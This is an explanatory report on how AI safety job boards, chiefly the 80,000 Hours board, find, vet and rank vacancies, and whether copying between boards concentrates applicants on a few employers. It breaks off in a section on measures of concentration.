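# How AI safety job boards choose what to list, and whether they send applicants to the same few employers

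## What are curated AI safety job boards, and how many people use them?

A curated job board is a website that lists only the vacancies its editors think are worth readers' attention. On a general jobs site, employers post or pay for their own advertisements, and readers sort through them. AI safety boards curate listings for work that might keep advanced AI from doing great harm. This work extends beyond laboratory research, and 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* has separate guides to technical research, governance and policy, security, hardware, and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing more people into the field.

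Such a board saves its readers a lot of work. A software engineer looking through two hundred openings at an AI company can't easily tell which ones bear on safety, and the job titles seldom help. Choosing the listings also gives the editors some influence. If many thousands of people job-hunt from one shortlist, a few editors' choices could push them towards the same employers. It is hard to establish whether this happens. Editors can count vacancies and clicks and ask around about hires, but people apply on employers' own sites, where the editors mostly can't track them.

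### 80,000 Hours and its turn to AI

Most of the public evidence concerns the job board of 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers and is named for the rough number of hours in a working life. It developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good per unit of effort. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011, and it was called High Impact Careers for about a year, according to the EA Forum, an online forum for the movement. The nonprofit began as a student society at Oxford, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Benjamin Todd*.

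In its early years the organisation strongly emphasised "earning to give", taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay. From about 2015 it favoured direct work in research, advocacy and policy. A job board is much more useful for direct work, because people who want to do it have to find an employer hiring for it, whereas donors can earn money almost anywhere.

80,000 Hours had the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 and 37 in 2024, when it spent roughly $10.4 million, according to a review it published in 2025. Its *Half-year update* (2026) records 50 staff by early 2026, including 12 in career services, the team that runs the job board, one-to-one advising and headhunting. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

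In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its active effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the staff thought AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have guessed five years earlier. They also thought that laws and norms around the technology could still be influenced, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do this. They called the change a bet and accepted that other causes would get less attention.

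The announcement changed the job board less than it might suggest. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, and AI vacancies on the board were rising well before the announcement. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, with a record in January 2025, though some of that rise may come from editors getting better at finding jobs. Posting a global health vacancy also takes little away from the search for AI vacancies, whereas a long article on global health takes time that a writer could spend on AI. So the staff kept the other causes on the board but set a higher standard for listing them.

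80,000 Hours announced a sharper cut in July 2026. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager said it would stop listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. AI capabilities had grown faster that year than the manager expected, and the manager thought experienced people would do more good working on AI. The board kept entry-level and junior roles in those three fields, with no changes planned for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also made links to other boards more prominent for readers who wanted the removed jobs.

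### The employers

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and are the employers people argue about most. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, says that these companies offer high pay, fast growth and access to technology that nobody outside has, but that their employees may help speed up the danger.

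Safety nonprofits work on the same problems from outside the companies. Think tanks study policy, and working at one often leads to a job in government. Some governments have set up technical bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In October 2026, its vacancy page listed eight openings, including one for a senior software engineer on chemical and biological risks. Several of the eight were open invitations to express interest, not specific jobs. Universities employ researchers and take doctoral students. The career guide suggests Berkeley, for instance, to graduate students who want connections in AI.

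There are also training fellowships, which are not quite jobs. MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, trains people to do research on making AI systems behave as intended, and the Horizon Fellowship prepares people for policy work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide on a personal website, says such programmes generally take people from outside the usual academic and company routes, cover their costs or charge them nothing, and admit them in cohorts. Most recruit once or twice a year, and the application windows are short.

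Nonprofits posted most of the AI vacancies that 80,000 Hours listed in 2023 and 2024, although companies and government both overtook them for a while in early 2024. 80,000 Hours warned that this may be partly because it is a nonprofit that works with other nonprofits, and so hears about their jobs first. The board also lists only public vacancies. Employers often told the staff that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those posts, so the board may show senior people less of the job market than it shows junior people.

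### Career capital, clicks and placements

80,000 Hours lists a role if it could help to solve a major global problem, or if it would build career capital, meaning the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials that let someone do more good later. Many roles meet both tests, but some are listed even though nobody expects the work itself to do much good straight away. For example, the board's manager hopes that people who take the junior global health jobs kept after the 2026 cut will learn habits such as careful estimation and then move into AI work. A listing is therefore weak evidence that the editors care most about the problem the employer works on.

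The usual measure of the board's use is the number of vacancy clicks, which are counted when readers follow the link from a listing to the employer's own advertisement. The 2025 review gives yearly totals for clicks and vacancies, and dividing the first by the second gives the average number of clicks per vacancy.

| Year | Vacancies published | Vacancy clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
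| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

Vacancies tripled over the period, while clicks rose more than six and a half times. Annual growth in vacancies had slowed to less than 6% by 2024, but clicks still grew by 23% that year.

More traffic to the main website explains only part of this, because visits there less than doubled between 2020 and 2024. 80,000 Hours attributes some of it to making the board easier to use. The newsletter probably also helped. Its subscriber list tripled over the same years, and the sign-up form on the 80,000 Hours jobs page advertises both jobs and research updates.

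The growth may not have lasted. The board's team missed its click target for the last quarter of 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributed to time spent on a new user portal. Visits to the main website fell that year after the organisation cut back its marketing. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 job advertisement, puts the site's traffic at 3.5 million visits a year, compared with 6.6 million in 2024. The two counts may use different methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

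None of these figures is a number of people. The 2024 total comes to about 80,000 clicks a month, which would mean 40,000 users if a typical user clicked on two vacancies a month, or 4,000 if a typical user clicked on twenty. The EA Opportunities Board, a smaller curated board, does count visitors. It had about 7,900 a month in mid-2026, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025, according to the announcement *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*. Around 45% of visitors, or roughly 3,500 people a month, clicked through to a role.

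Clicks also don't show how many people applied, because the share that lead to applications varies a great deal. Appcast's *Recruitment Marketing Benchmark Report* (2026), from a company that sells recruitment advertising, counted 302 million clicks and 27.4 million applications on American job advertisements, or about 9 applications per 100 clicks. The firm's British figures, in City AM's *Appcast Releases 2026 U.K. Recruitment Marketing Benchmark Report as Labour Market Softens*, give about 24 per 100. At those two rates, the 2024 clicks would have produced between about 87,000 and 235,000 applications. The range is only illustrative, because readers of a curated board might be less likely to apply than people who click on paid advertisements, or much more likely, and nobody has published the data to settle it. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a test version of its user portal, which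 lets people track their applications, so the organisation may eventually be able to say more.

The same problem complicates comparisons with general jobs sites. CharityJob's *Recruiter Insights for April 2026* (2026) gives an average of 55 clicks per job for the first quarter of that year, less than a third of 80,000 Hours' 175, but CharityJob counts only clicks on the "Apply" button. Many people read an advertisement without clicking "Apply", so CharityJob's 55 clicks could easily reflect more serious interest than 80,000 Hours' 175.

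A placement is a job, fellowship or other position that someone found through a board. When 80,000 Hours published its review, it knew of 142 placements for 2024 and thought the true number might be up to three times higher.

### What an average leaves out

The average of 175 clicks per vacancy in 2024 doesn't show how evenly clicks were spread. Every vacancy could have drawn 175 clicks, or 550 vacancies, a tenth of the total, could have drawn four-fifths of the clicks. In the second case, those 550 would have averaged about 1,400 clicks each and the other 4,948 about 39. Likewise, the rise in the average from 81 to 175 isn't evidence that applicants concentrated on fewer vacancies. Clicks could have roughly doubled on every vacancy, or risen sharply on a few and stayed flat on the rest.

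A company with 100 listings would collect about 17,500 clicks even if every vacancy on the board were equally popular. Clicks could therefore be concentrated on a few employers that list many jobs, even if no single job drew an unusual number.

The only published breakdown of users' interest is by subject, not employer. 80,000 Hours reported in July 2026 that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Another 4% had clicked on a balance of roles, and 8% only or mostly on others. By comparison, AI-related roles made up about 23% of vacancies in 2024 (about 1,260 of 5,498, at 105 a month).

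The comparison is rough because the 88% counts people rather than clicks, it covers a later period, and "relevant to transformative AI" may include more jobs than "AI-related" did. The AI share of the listings has probably risen too. But it would have had to rise a great deal to match readers' interest, so readers probably do favour some parts of the board heavily. This could reflect their own preferences or the board's layout, since the editors began giving AI roles more prominence in the same period.

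The rest of this report treats three questions separately: what the boards list, where people apply, and what a listing implies about an employer or a research agenda (a programme of work built on one view of what makes AI dangerous). Anyone can answer the first by looking at a board. The second is much harder to answer, and a few famous employers could attract many applicants even from a perfectly balanced list. The third depends on what the editors mean by a listing and how readers interpret it, so counting clicks can't settle it.

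## How does 80,000 Hours decide which roles to list and which to show first?

The 80,000 Hours job board's staff look for vacancies, review them and publish the ones they think are good enough. According to the board's FAQ, they keep a list of organisations whose vacancy pages they check regularly. They also hear about jobs from outside experts, colleagues, and anyone who submits a link through a form on the site. Each of these steps is easier for some employers than others, and the order in which the site displays the roles then affects which ones readers notice.

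### Finding the vacancies

80,000 Hours listed 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024, or about 22 every working day. When it advertised for a new head of the board in early 2022, it described collecting vacancies from hundreds of sources, with one curator and an outsourced team compiling a weekly update. It now publishes vacancies in daily batches. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours reported that over two years it had more than halved the time core staff spend running the board, partly by automating the work. According to the FAQ, staff choose the roles, and the only use of AI it mentions is summarising job descriptions as bullet points.

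Checking vacancy pages finds only the jobs that employers advertise. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, has estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism (EA) movement are made without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior hires. This is his impression, which he is well placed to form, and it covers EA organisations in general rather than AI safety employers. If it is even roughly right, checking vacancy pages would miss most senior jobs.

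### What the editors look for

To be listed, a role needs only to help solve a major problem or build career capital, and the site makes some attempt to show which applies. Roles listed mainly as preparation are tagged "Career development", and readers can filter them out. A copy of the front page of 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, apparently from June 2024, lists 897 roles, with 133 tagged as career development in policy and government and 62 as technical career development. The first group included White House internships, and the second included a job writing about AI for the technology site TechRadar. A senior post in Microsoft's "responsible AI" work, by contrast, appeared under AI safety.

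The filter doesn't completely separate the two criteria. According to the FAQ, career capital is also a main benefit of many junior roles listed directly under a problem such as AI safety, and those roles remain visible when a reader hides the career development ones. The FAQ adds that promising small organisations often need to build a strong team before they can achieve much, so some roles are listed for what the employer may achieve later.

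Both criteria have a minimum standard, which the staff call the bar and which is the same for every reader. 80,000 Hours accepts that this leaves out some jobs that would be the best available option for a particular person, but says it gives readers a clear view of what the editors think the best options are. The bar also changes over time. The experienced roles that the editors dropped in July 2026 had met it until then.

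Barnes has described more rules in comments on the EA Forum. The board doesn't list jobs at frontier AI companies if the work would advance "capabilities" (what the models can do) rather than safety. The editors also won't list a job they think does harm overall, even if a well-meaning person might do less harm in it than someone else, or a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly. Barnes allowed a possible exception for a job that would do harm if the average recruit took it but good if a typical reader of the board did, but couldn't think of an example.

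### A review of less than a minute

The editors normally spend less than a minute on the details of a vacancy when they already know the employer and the type of role. They often take longer when the employer is unfamiliar or they are unsure about the role, and they sometimes ask outside experts or colleagues who know the field.

Spending one minute on each vacancy published in 2024 would have taken about 92 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. The actual total must be higher, because editors also look at roles they reject and spend longer on the hard cases. Spending ten minutes on every vacancy would have taken more than 900 hours, about half of one person's working year, which shows why editors spend longer only on the hard cases.

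In under a minute, an editor can read the title, team, seniority and perhaps a few lines about the work, but can't consider whether the project is a good idea. So the decision must rest largely on what the editors already think about the employer and that kind of job. This is easiest to see at the large companies. 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic*, the board's page about that company, shows only roles in safety, policy and security, so an editor looking at an Anthropic vacancy mostly has to work out which team is hiring. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* has the same restriction, even though the editors say there that they would recommend almost none of the company's roles.

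The editors sort smaller employers' vacancies in a similar way. AE Studio is a software company that uses its commercial work to fund research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The data that 80,000 Hours generated for the company's page on the board on 31 August 2026 contained two roles: an alignment research manager and an alignment scientist or engineer. A note referred readers to the company's own site for any other roles.

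The team can reverse a quick decision. After a discussion on the EA Forum about jobs at AI companies, Barnes said the team had taken down a "prompt engineer / librarian" role because they had concluded it fell below the bar. In the FAQ, the team invites people to report jobs they think are harmful and good jobs the editors have missed.

The editors' opinion of an organisation affects whether they check its vacancy page, how long they spend on each role, and occasionally whether any of its roles stay up. Barnes took down all the opportunities from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it, and didn't announce the decision. The stated policy, however, is to assess roles rather than organisations, and the editors do seem to choose among a company's vacancies.

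### The advantage of being known

Suppose two employers advertise equally useful jobs on the same day, but only one of them is on the list that the staff check. The staff will probably find that employer's vacancy themselves, look at it briefly and publish it. They will learn of the other employer only if an expert mentions it, a colleague happens to know it, or somebody fills in the form. Its vacancy then gets the longer review, which could be fairer but takes time that the staff don't have much of, and the application deadline may be approaching.

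80,000 Hours is open about this problem. Its FAQ names four kinds of role that the board may under-represent:

- roles in problem areas where the staff have less expertise
- roles at new organisations that they haven't heard of
- roles at large organisations with too many vacancies to review
- roles outside the United States and Britain, partly because the staff find it harder to vet vacancies that aren't in English

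The first, second and fourth of these put employers outside the staff's usual circle at a disadvantage. That circle probably leans towards effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours and many of its contacts grew out of. A new nonprofit whose founders meet the staff at conferences may be on the list before it has hired anyone, while an established research group at a university in Seoul might have to introduce itself. Barnes has told job-seekers that almost all high-impact roles are outside EA organisations, and that the board tries to find the most promising ones but "won't catch everything".

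The third kind is a disadvantage of size, so it can affect even very familiar employers. The staff can read every vacancy at a nonprofit with twelve employees, but not at a national government. In November 2026, the board's organisations page showed 15 open roles for the whole United States government, 14 for the British government and 39 for Anthropic. Governments may well have had few suitable jobs open at the time. But part of the gap could exist because governments are harder to search: an AI company puts its vacancies on one page and groups them by team, whereas a government spreads them over many departments and describes them in its own terms. If so, the process most favours employers that are both well known and easy to search.

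Not all of this is favouritism, because the staff know an employer partly from having looked at its work and thought well of it. Checking a page that lists good jobs every month is also likely to turn up more per hour than searching for unknown employers. A new employer has to go through the slow route only once if the staff then add it to their list. 80,000 Hours hasn't published how many vacancies its editors reject, or whether they reject more from unfamiliar employers than from familiar ones of similar quality, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is.

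The advantage probably also varies by subject. After the 2025 change of strategy, the staff began to rely more on outside evaluators for global health, climate change and animal welfare, and warned that they might miss less established organisations in those fields. Barnes said much of the time spent searching for new roles and assessing borderline ones would move to AI safety. This should help lesser-known AI employers, whose roles the staff are less likely to find without searching.

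All this fits the FAQ's advice to take a listing as a positive sign but read nothing into the absence of one. The advice is sensible but may be hard to follow in a hurry, because someone who searches the board for AI policy jobs and finds thirty isn't likely to think about the ones the editors never saw.

### The formulas behind the order

Most visitors look at very little of the board. According to the 2022 job advertisement, more than 180,000 users visited the board in 2021 and made 221,906 vacancy clicks, or about 1.2 each. Users were spending around 670 hours a month on the board in total, which works out at less than three minutes each over a year. These averages combine serious job seekers with people who arrived from a search engine and left, and web statistics often count someone with a phone and a laptop twice. Even so, a role on the fifth screen will get much less attention than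 a role on the first.

Readers can sort the listings in four ways. "New" sorts roles by the day they were published, and the editors move some roles up or down within each day's batch according to their own rating. "Closing" puts the nearest deadlines first. "Recent Ranked" and "Ranked" combine the editors' rating with the age of the listing. Their formula is adapted from an old one at Hacker News, where programmers share and vote on links, with the editors' rating in place of readers' votes.

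Let *r* be the rating and *d* the age of the listing in working days, with the day of publication as day 1. The site calculates a score for each role and puts the highest first:

- Recent Ranked: score = 1000 × (*r* + 1) / *d*^1.8
- Ranked: score = 1000 × (*r* + 1) / *d*^1.1

The 1000 only makes the numbers easier to read. Adding 1 to the rating lets a role rated 0 still get a score. The exponent, which is the only difference between the two formulas, controls how fast a role's score falls as it ages. By the following Monday (*d* = 6), a role published on a Monday has about 4% of its original score under Recent Ranked and about 14% under Ranked.

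For example, suppose the editors rated one role 9 and published it three working days ago, so that *d* = 4, and rated another role 1 and published it today. Under Recent Ranked, the older role scores 1000 × 10 / 4^1.8, or about 825, and the new one scores 2,000, so the new role appears first. Under Ranked, the older role appears first because it scores about 2,176 and the new one still scores 2,000. One working day later, the older role's score falls to about 1,703, and any role rated 1 and published that day would appear above it.

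These ratings are made up, because 80,000 Hours gives the formulas but not the scale the ratings use. The scale greatly affects how long a highly rated role stays above newer ones. The table shows, for three possible scales, how many working days a role with the highest possible rating would stay above a new role rated 0.

| Highest possible rating | Days on top, Recent Ranked | Days on top, Ranked |
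|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 100 | 12 | 66 |

If the ratings are only 0 or 1, even a favourite role drops below all new arrivals on its second working day, although further down the list it can still outrank roles published a few days after it. If the ratings go up to 100, a favourite role could stay above new arrivals for three months under Ranked. The formulas take the rating from a field called "Daily Ranking", so the editors may compare each role only with others in that day's batch. If so, a high rating on a slow day might not mean the same as a high rating on a busy one.

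The FAQ also doesn't say which of the four orders visitors see by default. In the June 2024 copy of the front page, the first 20 roles had all gone up that day, which suggests either New or Recent Ranked. A year later, the 2025 review said the team was testing sorting methods that used relevance as well as date, so the default had probably been based on date alone. In its update for the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours said it had tested other ranking algorithms and the existing one performed best. It didn't say which algorithm that was or what "best" meant. The team had a target for clicks, so it may have compared the algorithms by clicks, but the order that gets the most clicks doesn't necessarily lead people to the most useful jobs.

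Any order that depends heavily on date also helps employers who advertise often. A company that posts a new role every week will nearly always have something near the top, while a nonprofit that hires once a year will be there for a few days. Each vacancy is treated the same, but an occasional visitor will see the company's name far more often. Reposting has a similar effect, and two of the first 20 roles in the June 2024 copy were labelled "Reposted today".

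Readers who don't want to rely on the board's order can sign up for daily emails about new roles in the categories they choose, or open the full list as a spreadsheet and sort it themselves.

### Highlighted roles, the organisations page and personal matches

Since 2025 the editors have also tagged some roles as "highlighted". When the organisation announced its new strategy, Barnes explained that the team thought the best roles on the board could do much more good than the rest. After talking to experts, the team had "some guess" at which roles those were and wanted to feature them a little more strongly. The current front page, 80,000 Hours' *Jobs*, has a filter that shows only highlighted roles.

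The older version of this feature highlighted employers. In June 2024, filtering for "Highlighted organisations" left 354 of the 897 roles, or about two-fifths of the board. A filter like that applies the editors' view of an employer to all its listings, good or mediocre. Tagging single roles lets the editors be more selective, and in principle it could direct readers to one excellent job at an obscure employer. Whether it does depends on the experts, who presumably also know some organisations better than others.

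The board still has an organisations page, which had 54 entries in November 2026. Two of these were collections of policy roles rather than single employers. The page used to show the top organisations in each problem area, but in 2025 the staff refocused it on places with promising work on AGI, including some in biosecurity. It leaves out many employers whose jobs appear elsewhere on the board. Six entries had no open roles, so the page also introduces readers to organisations they might want to watch.

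The entries start with nine large employers in alphabetical order, from AE Studio to the US government, followed by smaller ones, also in alphabetical order. The page therefore seems to sort by size first, which puts Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the first six names. This may be a side effect of the design rather than a recommendation. AE Studio is listed first, but the data behind its own page has a separate yes-or-no field for whether an organisation is "top recommended", and the value for AE Studio was no.

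The newest feature gives different readers different lists. The test version of the user portal recommends jobs, and the front page now offers opportunities "matched to your background" along with a personalised chat. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain on its site how it makes the matches. If they depend mostly on skills and experience, a security engineer and a policy graduate could see almost entirely different employers, but two engineers with similar CVs could both see the same few jobs first if the editors' ratings also count.

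## How do other boards choose, and do they choose independently?

A good job that the 80,000 Hours staff never saw could still reach applicants through another board if that board's editors do their own searching. Four other boards list a fair number of AI safety jobs. They differ a lot in purpose, but much less in where their AI listings come from.

### Four boards with different aims

Probably Good, a career advice organisation that covers many causes, runs the broadest of the four boards. It opened the board in 2024 for people who want their work to do good but may never have heard of EA and might otherwise search general nonprofit jobs sites. In the EA Forum thread about the launch, *Can I get alerts when new jobs get added matching my criteria?*, Probably Good said 80,000 Hours had more roles related to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and that its own board would focus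 more on other areas, such as global health and climate change.

The board has grown quickly since then. Probably Good's *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* (2025) reported more than 800 roles and a plan to look for causes, regions and employers that get too little attention in EA. By May 2026 the board listed more than 1,600 roles, according to *Probably Good's Quick takes*. The April 2026 post *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* mentions well over 100,000 clicks on roles. 80,000 Hours had more than 960,000 in 2024, so it probably has far more readers, though Probably Good may well list more jobs.

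Software collects many of the vacancies Probably Good lists, and people then check them against its criteria, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Job Board Support Contractor*, a 2025 advertisement for contractors to do the checking. The criteria are deliberately broad. About 20% of the roles, which would be roughly 320 out of 1,600, are at "highlighted" organisations, where Probably Good is more confident that the work does good. It thinks many people should consider the other 80% too, because a job's value also depends on how well it suits the person, how many more people the field can absorb, and what would happen if they didn't take it.

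The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA movement, runs the EA Opportunities Board. Students and young professionals ran the board for years as a list of internships, volunteering and part-time work. CEA took it over in early 2025 and added full-time roles in April 2026. In May, the board listed 279 full-time roles. Its AI safety and policy category had 171 opportunities of all types.

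An older version of the site, EA Opportunities, had an unusually explicit rule that every listing had to help in at least two of four ways, which included building skills and testing whether a career suits you. CEA may have since dropped the rule. In September 2025 Agnes Hasselblad, who was developing the board, wrote in *No one knows what the Opportunities board is* that she still had to clarify the criteria. Listings still carry "routes to impact" labels, but in October 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board gave a grantmaking job at the OpenAI Foundation only one, for direct impact.

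AISafety.com, which is closer to this report's subject, is a project of Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds websites and other digital tools for people in AI safety and advertises for volunteers to help. Its jobs page says that many roles don't require technical skills, and has filters for skills, experience, role type and location.

The newest of the four, AI Safety Careers, is still in beta. Its criteria page covers alignment, governance, evaluations (tests of what models can and will do), red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), compliance, and technical roles at frontier AI companies. Employers can submit vacancies for free, and the site reviews them before listing. In May 2026 its *AI Safety Jobs* page had 237 active roles.

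### Borderline roles

The maker of AI Safety Careers was unsure how to handle jobs on the edge of the field and asked prospective users about them. These included jobs in evaluation infrastructure, data platforms for training models, trust and safety (stopping people from abusing a product), and compliance. A job title is rarely enough to decide these cases, because the same work can serve different purposes at different employers.

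For example, in May 2026 the site listed two infrastructure jobs next to each other. One was to run the cloud systems for evaluation tools at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other, at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, was to build systems that evaluate models and improve their performance. Both descriptions mention evaluation, but METR's tools help outsiders judge how dangerous a model is, while xAI's systems probably help make the next model better.

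A third job is harder to defend. AI Safety Careers' *Remote AI Safety Jobs* included a "Legal & Compliance Tutor" at xAI, paid $45 to $100 an hour and filed under compliance and risk management. The work was to label legal and compliance data to improve the company's models at tasks such as contract analysis, not to oversee xAI's own compliance.

80,000 Hours is stricter. It omits capabilities jobs at frontier companies, and Barnes has said that it also omits some OpenAI jobs that sound like safety work, because the staff aren't confident that they are. It has still listed some borderline data jobs. Remmelt, an EA Forum user who had complained about several listings, reported that 80,000 Hours took down a software engineering job on a "Human Data Team" because it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested. Remmelt said that little else had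 changed and that the board still listed jobs that helped AI companies to grow commercially.

AI Safety Careers includes more jobs and relies on labels. On its criteria page, the board acknowledges that some roles aren't purely about safety and says it categorises them and adds a short explanation where possible. This could suit a compliance lawyer who already knows the field and wants to see everything. It is riskier for a newcomer, who might mistake the xAI infrastructure job for safety work because the page that listed it describes its contents as "roles focused on reducing risks from advanced AI systems".

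Probably Good's highlighting is a compromise between these two approaches, because a reader can see the whole board or only the employers that the staff are most confident in. But the filter works by organisation, so it can't separate a safety job from a product job at the same company, which is the distinction that matters most at a frontier company.

### Where the listings come from

Suppose three boards each miss 30% of the good jobs. If their editors search separately and their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7% of those jobs will be missing from all three boards (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If two of the boards copy the third, all three will miss the same 30%. Real boards would usually fall in between, because editors who search separately still know many of the same people.

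Copying can also make a listing look better supported than it is. Someone who sees a job on three boards may think three sets of editors recommend it, when perhaps only one person looked at it, and for less than a minute.

Boards that search separately can list jobs that others don't, as a small example from animal welfare shows. In the 2024 thread about Probably Good's launch, a commenter counted around 83 positions on the board of Animal Advocacy Careers, a specialist organisation, and 51 on 80,000 Hours' board. Even if the specialist board included all 51, it had at least 32 or so that 80,000 Hours didn't list. An Animal Advocacy Careers staff member said in the same thread that the boards were unlikely to match because they monitored different organisations and applied different rules.

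AI safety has lost one such specialist board, which was run by AI Safety Fundamentals, a provider of introductory courses on the subject. *Working on AI Safety* says that the organisation no longer maintains a board and recommends 80,000 Hours' board, which has a wider range of jobs. AI Safety Fundamentals still picks out some opportunities for its newsletter. The decision probably saved its staff a lot of duplicated work, and most readers may have been better off with the longer list, but it left one fewer team maintaining its own list.

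80,000 Hours makes its listings easy to reuse through a public spreadsheet and, according to a commenter on *Probably Good's Quick takes*, a data feed that other software can read. The commenter had built a job-search tool for a relative that combined roles from 80,000 Hours, Probably Good, LinkedIn and several other sites, then used a language model to pick the best matches. Combining listings this way makes a person less dependent on any one board, while a board that takes most of its roles from one source makes its users more dependent on that source.

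The Effective Altruism (EA) Opportunities Board gets most of its opportunities from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, according to a notice on the board. In July 2026, it included most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of those that Probably Good highlights, according to a footnote to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*. For AI safety, the main source must be 80,000 Hours, because Probably Good itself sends people who want to work on AI to 80,000 Hours.

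Copying the listings brings 80,000 Hours' choices to a larger audience. Before CEA added the full-time roles, it found that 48% of the board's visitors weren't using other popular boards to look for EA jobs. The added reach helps the employers on the list, but not those that 80,000 Hours missed.

AISafety.com also appears to copy from 80,000 Hours' board, though the evidence is indirect. A test copy of what seems to be its jobs page, from early March 2026, lists roles for a malaria researcher at GiveWell, volunteers at the Shrimp Welfare Project and vaccine scientists in Hyderabad. An editor choosing AI safety jobs by hand wouldn't pick any of these, but they all fit the wider range of causes that 80,000 Hours covers. The oldest entry, dated January 2020, is an invitation to get career advice from 80,000 Hours. The page also lists volunteering at AISafety.com itself, in the same format as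 other organisations' vacancies.

The test page's experience tags also match the labels Barnes once used to break down 80,000 Hours' biosecurity listings. Both have entry-level, junior (1–4 years), mid (5–9 years), senior (10 years or more) and "multiple experience levels".

A second test copy, made a day or so later, shows 56 listings posted over a full working week, from Monday 2 March to Friday 6 March. Judging by their titles and employers, 14 of them, or a quarter, were in global health or animal welfare, as you would expect from an unfiltered import. But 56 is only about half the number that 80,000 Hours published in an average week in 2024. AISafety.com may have been importing only part of the list, or 80,000 Hours may have published less that week. The public version of the page may filter out the unrelated jobs. That would make it a better AI safety board, but 80,000 Hours would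 still have chosen its AI listings.

The evidence on whether AI Safety Careers chooses independently is mixed. It lists its sources as employers' vacancy pages, recruitment software, direct submissions and "publicly available sources", which could include other boards. Like the AISafety.com test page, it spells out METR's name as "Model Evaluation and Threat Research", although the organisation normally uses the initials, and it writes locations in a similar style. These similarities are weak evidence that it draws on other boards, because two sites can easily format a place name the same way. The xAI jobs are better evidence that it chooses independently, since 80,000 Hours' policy should have kept the infrastructure role off the 80,000 Hours board. AI Safety Careers therefore seems to do at least some of its own searching, and its looser criteria may be a downside of that.

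Nobody has published a job-by-job comparison of the boards. CEA says that by July 2026 the EA Opportunities Board listed most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles, which could mean 55% or 95%. Measuring the overlap in AI safety would also require a separate figure, because a board that copied every AI job but found its own global health jobs could have a modest overlap overall.

### The division of causes in 2026

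The boards' staff also talk to one another. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its board in July 2026, it said it had been coordinating with CEA, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers so that those groups could keep supporting the employers it had dropped. Probably Good and 80,000 Hours had already helped CEA when it began importing full-time roles that April.

The organisations described the resulting division between their boards in the comments on CEA's announcement. Probably Good recommended 80,000 Hours for AI safety and policy, its own highlighted roles or CEA's board for jobs with more certain impact, and its own full board for the widest choice. Barnes agreed, and added Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare. He said he was glad to have several strong boards "based on our different philosophies".

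Jian Xin Lim, who helps organise the EA group in Cambridge, wasn't sure that people needed so many boards. Lim asked why anyone should recommend anything else if the EA Opportunities Board had most of the good roles from the other two. Barnes replied that the boards had different filters and that his own might diverge further as 80,000 Hours improved its automated career adviser. Manuel Allgaier, another forum user, had suggested in 2025 that a single board combine the listings from three existing ones, perhaps with a link from effectivealtruism.org. CEA's board, which is on that site, is now fairly close to this idea.

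The division makes sense for job-seekers because each board can concentrate on what its staff know best, and a nurse interested in malaria no longer has to search through AI jobs. It also preserves some independence between causes, because Probably Good can still list the senior global health jobs that 80,000 Hours has dropped.

Within AI safety it has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours has the most expertise there, so the other organisations send people to its board or import its listings. A vacancy that its staff overlook or reject therefore has few other ways onto a well-known board. Probably Good already looks for overlooked employers and would be well placed to find some of those vacancies, but AI safety is the only field where it tells people to start elsewhere.

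## How concentrated are listings, applications and hires?

Other boards copy 80,000 Hours' AI safety listings or send people to them, so it matters how widely those jobs are spread among employers. Even if the list is varied, its readers could all apply to the same three employers, and an employer with many applicants may hire very few of them. For example, a company might have 5% of the listings, 30% of the applications and 10% of the hires. The public figures for listings are fairly good, but for applications there are only scattered numbers from particular jobs and programmes, and nobody has published a breakdown by employer.

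### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the top few employers. If five employers receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of all applications, the top two have 80% between them. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish this case from one where the top two have 40% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, takes every share into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

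0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415

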